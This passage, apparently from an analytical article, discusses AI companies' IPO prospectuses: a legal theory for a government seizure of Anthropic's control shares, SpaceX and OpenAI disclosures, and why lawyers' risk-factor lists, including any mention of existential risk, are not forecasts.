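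Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and engineers to leave, and he calls the legal approach novel. The price is the weakest part of his argument. Courts usually base compensation on what a willing buyer would pay, and many buyers would pay an enormous amount to control Anthropic, even without a share of its profits. A president would also need legal authority for the seizure, which the Supreme Court ruled Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. Still, Porcaro has found a real oddity. The founders kept the special shares partly to protect the company's mission from investors, which made control of the company a separate piece of property that a government could try to take.

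The other companies have disclosed less about government control. SpaceX warns in its filing that it could lose business if its relations with federal agencies worsen, according to Mint. This is a standard warning for a government contractor. OpenAI had hired the law firms Cooley and Wachtell to work on its listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). It does not appear to have published a prospectus since Altman decided to wait.

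Legal liability makes companies write these documents more carefully, but the documents still aren't forecasts. A company can get into trouble for leaving out an important risk but hardly ever for including an unlikely one, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of. If Anthropic did list nationalization, that shows only that somebody thought it possible. Leaving it out would be better evidence of what the directors expected, because they would risk lawsuits if they seriously expected a takeover and didn't disclose it.

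Companies also have reasons to tone a warning down. The State of AI, a news site, wrote before the filing that Anthropic would give evidence to hostile lawyers and senators if it described the danger as bluntly as its staff do, but that its employees would be on record contradicting it if it played the danger down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic leaned toward playing it down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. Amodei has been blunter in interviews, where he can't be sued over his estimate of the chance of civilizational collapse.
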